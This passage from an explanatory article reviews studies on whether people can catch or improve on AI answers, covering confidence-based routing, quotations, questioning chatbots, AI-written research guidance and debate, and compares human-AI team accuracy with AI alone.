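confidence = runs that gave the most common verdict ÷ all valid runs

The AI's verdict stood if its confidence was above 0.62. Otherwise, the raters' majority vote decided. For example, if the AI's runs split 40 to 10, its confidence is 0.8 and its verdict stands. If they split 29 to 21, its confidence is 0.58, so the raters decide.

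The rule sent 280 sentences, or 14.6%, to people. On these sentences the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Combining the two raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. The gain follows from a simple formula:

gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on those cases)

Here that is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points. Sending every sentence to people would instead have lowered accuracy by about 7 points.

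The rule still left more than half of the AI's mistakes unchecked by a person, because about 125 of the roughly 236 were in sentences where its confidence was above 0.62. The rule may also do slightly worse on new sentences, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. However, a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

### Evidence without a verdict

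The researchers next tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 doubtful sentences, even though its own verdicts on them were poor. They divided raters into ten groups of about 70. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output.

Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw only the search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, a statistically significant improvement. No other form of help produced a clear gain.

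When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw the quotations were right 79% of the time, significantly more often than raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, the quotations did no harm, and raters who saw them were right 64% of the time, compared with 62% without help. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 84% to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

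A verdict with a confidence score also caused overreliance, though the effect of a verdict alone was unclear. The display called even a score of 65% "low", so all 280 verdicts should have come with a warning. But because all the scores were low, they did little to show which verdicts were wrong.

Automation bias probably explains part of the harm, since a rater can adopt the AI's verdict and reasons without opening a source. Quotations leave the rater to decide what the evidence means, and they can be accurate and relevant even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

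Finally, the researchers collected more ratings with the quotations and took majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain some of this improvement, because the round was open to people who had taken part before. When the researchers compared separate groups, the quotations had added only 4 points to a single rater's accuracy on the doubtful sentences.

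### Why help lost its value with practice

In a later round with the same pool of raters, single raters without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the doubtful sentences. Seeing the full output, with verdict and confidence score, now lowered raters' odds of a right answer by about 27%. Routing doubtful cases to people still helped, and overall accuracy was 90.3%.

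Practised raters may have become better at finding and judging sources themselves, so the quotations added little that they would not have found anyway. A wrong verdict from the AI could still lead them to abandon a right answer, and this had more chances to happen now that they got more answers right on their own. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but the result means employers can't assume that AI help that works for new staff will keep working as they gain experience. Comparing staff who use the AI with a small group who don't would show when it stops helping.

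### Smaller gains on varied questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested similar methods on factual questions, long stories, reasoning puzzles and difficult academic questions. They compared GPT-5 mini with online participants between November 2025 and February 2026. Participants could search the web and use AI tools, but were not supposed to rely on AI alone. Unless stated, the figures below exclude the study's tests of spotting deceptive AI behaviour.

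On 768 test questions, the AI was right 67.8% of the time and the participants' majority vote 46.1%. The best routing rules, which used participants' confidence as well as the AI's, raised accuracy to 68.4%. They got four more answers right than the AI alone, which is too few to rule out chance.

Routing could improve accuracy only a little, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions in the whole collection, including the deception tests. The AI's confidence was a poor way to identify these cases, since many questions that were hard for the AI were also hard for people.

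For the questions on which the AI was least confident, the researchers also showed participants its two most likely answers with short explanations. On 105 of these questions, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 33.3%, compared with 30.5% for the AI alone. (With the deception tests included, it rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, and the AI scored 37.7%.)

Most of the improvement came from accepting right answers. Across all the tasks, participants gained 17 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. They gained 5 points on questions it had got wrong, which could be due to chance. They adopted an AI suggestion on those questions 61% of the time. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

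People got some questions right that the AI got wrong. Always choosing correctly between the AI's answer and the participants' unaided majority vote would have given about 48% accuracy on the 105 hard questions. For factual questions, the number of steps involved might help predict which to trust. All 12 factual questions that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only one search, such as finding the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced, while the AI was better at questions that required several facts in sequence.

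Xu and colleagues also had the AI split hard questions into smaller ones and ask people about the parts on which it was less than 80% confident. This raised majority-vote accuracy from 45% to 55% on 20 factual questions, compared with 30% for the AI, but lowered it from 50% to 8% on 12 graduate-level science questions. The AI was sometimes confident about every part and still wrong, so it didn't ask for help.

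### Questioning the AI

People can also question an AI to check its answer. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tested this with an early Anthropic chatbot in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams, or 100 questions about stories of about 5,000 words. They had five minutes for each story question, too little to read the whole story. They could ask the chatbot anything and restart the conversation to see whether its answer changed.

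| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the AI | 78% | 86% |

People with the AI beat both baselines by wide margins, but each result comes from only four participants. The researchers excluded a fifth participant in each group who scored so well alone (84% on the exams and 89% on the stories) that they hardly needed the AI. The researchers also showed participants the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked, unlike most reviewers of AI answers.

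Participants thought that questioning the AI had helped. Some asked about each answer option separately, while others asked for a quotation from the story and then looked it up. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations for *Confirmation bias*, they found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got an exam question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. Participants did best when they asked nothing. The researchers suggest that some of the gain came from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the AI's answer to the rest.

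Deferring to the AI only on unfamiliar questions can produce a higher score than the person or the AI would get alone, even if nobody checks the AI's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and picks one of four options at random for the rest. Alone, they score 40% + 60% × 25%, or 55%. If the AI is right 60% of the time, both on questions the person knows and on those they don't, then deferring to it on the unfamiliar ones gives 40% + 60% × 60%, or 76%. These scores are close to those in the exam experiment.

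But the person in this example would miss 60% of the AI's errors, because they reject its answer only when they already know a better one. On questions they can't answer, they would miss every error.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that participants used this strategy. They may have asked more about harder questions, which they were also more likely to get wrong. The story questions, whose answers participants could not have known in advance, showed no link between accuracy and conversation length. There, the chatbot's quotations may have helped people check its claims, as quotations helped the raters in Google DeepMind's study.

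Recchia and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 192 people and questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They recommended that participants use the questioning methods that had seemed to work before. Participants who talked with GPT-3.5 were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone.

### AI-written research guidance

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to outside sources. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew these answers were usually but not always right. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes per question, without using other AI tools.

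Half the participants also received six research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer. In one task, they had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 chose the version with *klaku*, which it translated as "cry", over the one with *krixa*, "scream". Its guidance was to look up both words first.

Participants with the guidance answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for those without it. Either group would have scored 75% by accepting all of GPT-4's answers, so about 16 hours of research per person did not improve accuracy over deferring to GPT-4. However, people moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

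Doing their own research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, often because people took finding nothing that contradicted an answer as confirmation of it. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed" the AI's answer and concluded it must be right. Another, deciding whether a court would admit some evidence, found several exceptions that seemed to allow it and no argument for the opposite answer.

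GPT-4's guidance often led people in unhelpful directions. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the research questions it had marked as high priority, the share was 55%. Better guidance might have worked, but it would need to identify where the original answer could be wrong, which GPT-4 had already failed to do.

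Incentives may also have mattered. Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse. The other 39 received $15 for each right answer (up to 45 answers), and guidance made no significant difference for them. Their instructions were also different, so it's unclear how much of the change came from the money.

### Debate

In a debate, two people or AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge chooses between them. Supporters of debate expect true arguments to have an advantage because an opponent can point out the flaws in false ones. Recchia and colleagues report that two studies, Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), found that judges did better with debate than with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

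The advisers in those consultancies argued for the right answer only half the time, so a judge who always trusted them would score 50%. Khan and colleagues also found that stronger AI advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often. Debate therefore beat advisers that were no more reliable than chance, whereas most people who ask an AI for help have an assistant that tries to give the right answer and usually succeeds.

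A harder comparison is "open consultancy", in which the AI argues for the answer it considers correct. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using any such method outperformed judges who received ordinary advice from a leading model.

Short exchanges have produced weaker results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters who saw the AI argue for both verdicts were no more accurate than raters without help. The raters who saw both arguments had twice as much text to read as any other group, and may have ignored it. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue for both sides. They note that earlier debates helped only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't.

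Arguments for both sides may still help people catch errors. In the chat experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants who read such arguments before talking to the AI were more accurate on questions the AI got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, closer to the AI's 75% but still below it.

In Si and colleagues' experiment, showing raters ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim, instead of a single explanation, raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong but lowered it by 14 points when the verdict was right. At those rates, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT's argument for it repeated the error, while its argument against it ranked Torre fifth. Raters without another source had to choose between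 two equally fluent statements.

With a more accurate AI, showing both sides would usually lower overall accuracy, even if it helped people catch some of the remaining errors. It would make more sense where missing an error does much more harm than a false alarm.

### When do human-AI teams do worse than the AI alone?

Most of these methods beat people working alone, but fewer beat the AI.

| Method | Study | People alone | People and AI together | AI alone |
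|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the AI's explanation | Si and colleagues | 59% | 74% | 78% |
| Questioning the AI, exam questions | Bowman and colleagues | 57% | 75% | 66% |
| Questioning the AI, law, medicine and Lojban | Recchia and colleagues | 55% | 69% | 75% |
| Researching the AI's answer with its guidance | Recchia and colleagues | – | 73% | 75% |
| Sending doubtful cases to people | *Human-AI Complementarity* | 80.6% | 89.3% | 87.7% |
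| The same, with quotations | *Human-AI Complementarity* | 80.6% | 91.3% | 87.7% |
| Sending doubtful cases to people, varied questions | Xu and colleagues | 46.1% | 68.4% | 67.8% |

According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Teams tended to lose accuracy when making decisions but do better when creating content. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone did not show a clear average loss.

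A likely reason is that people who are worse at a task than the AI overrule too many of its right answers, as the radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnoses did. For questions with two possible answers, overruling the AI improves accuracy only if

share of its wrong answers that people reject ÷ share of its right answers that people reject > number of its right answers ÷ number of its wrong answers

The raters who read ChatGPT's explanations rejected 35% of its wrong verdicts and 13% of its right ones, a ratio of 2.7. Rejections raise accuracy only if this ratio is higher than the number of right verdicts the AI gives for each wrong one. ChatGPT gave about 3.5, so the raters lowered its accuracy. The ratio would have to be above 9 for an AI that is right 90% of the time, and above 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. A reviewer who improves a weak AI's accuracy can therefore reduce a strong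 one's with the same judgment.

Sending people only the doubtful cases makes it easier for them to improve on the AI's verdicts. On the 280 sentences in Google DeepMind's study, the AI gave only about 1.5 right verdicts for every wrong one, so people could improve the result with much less reliable judgment.
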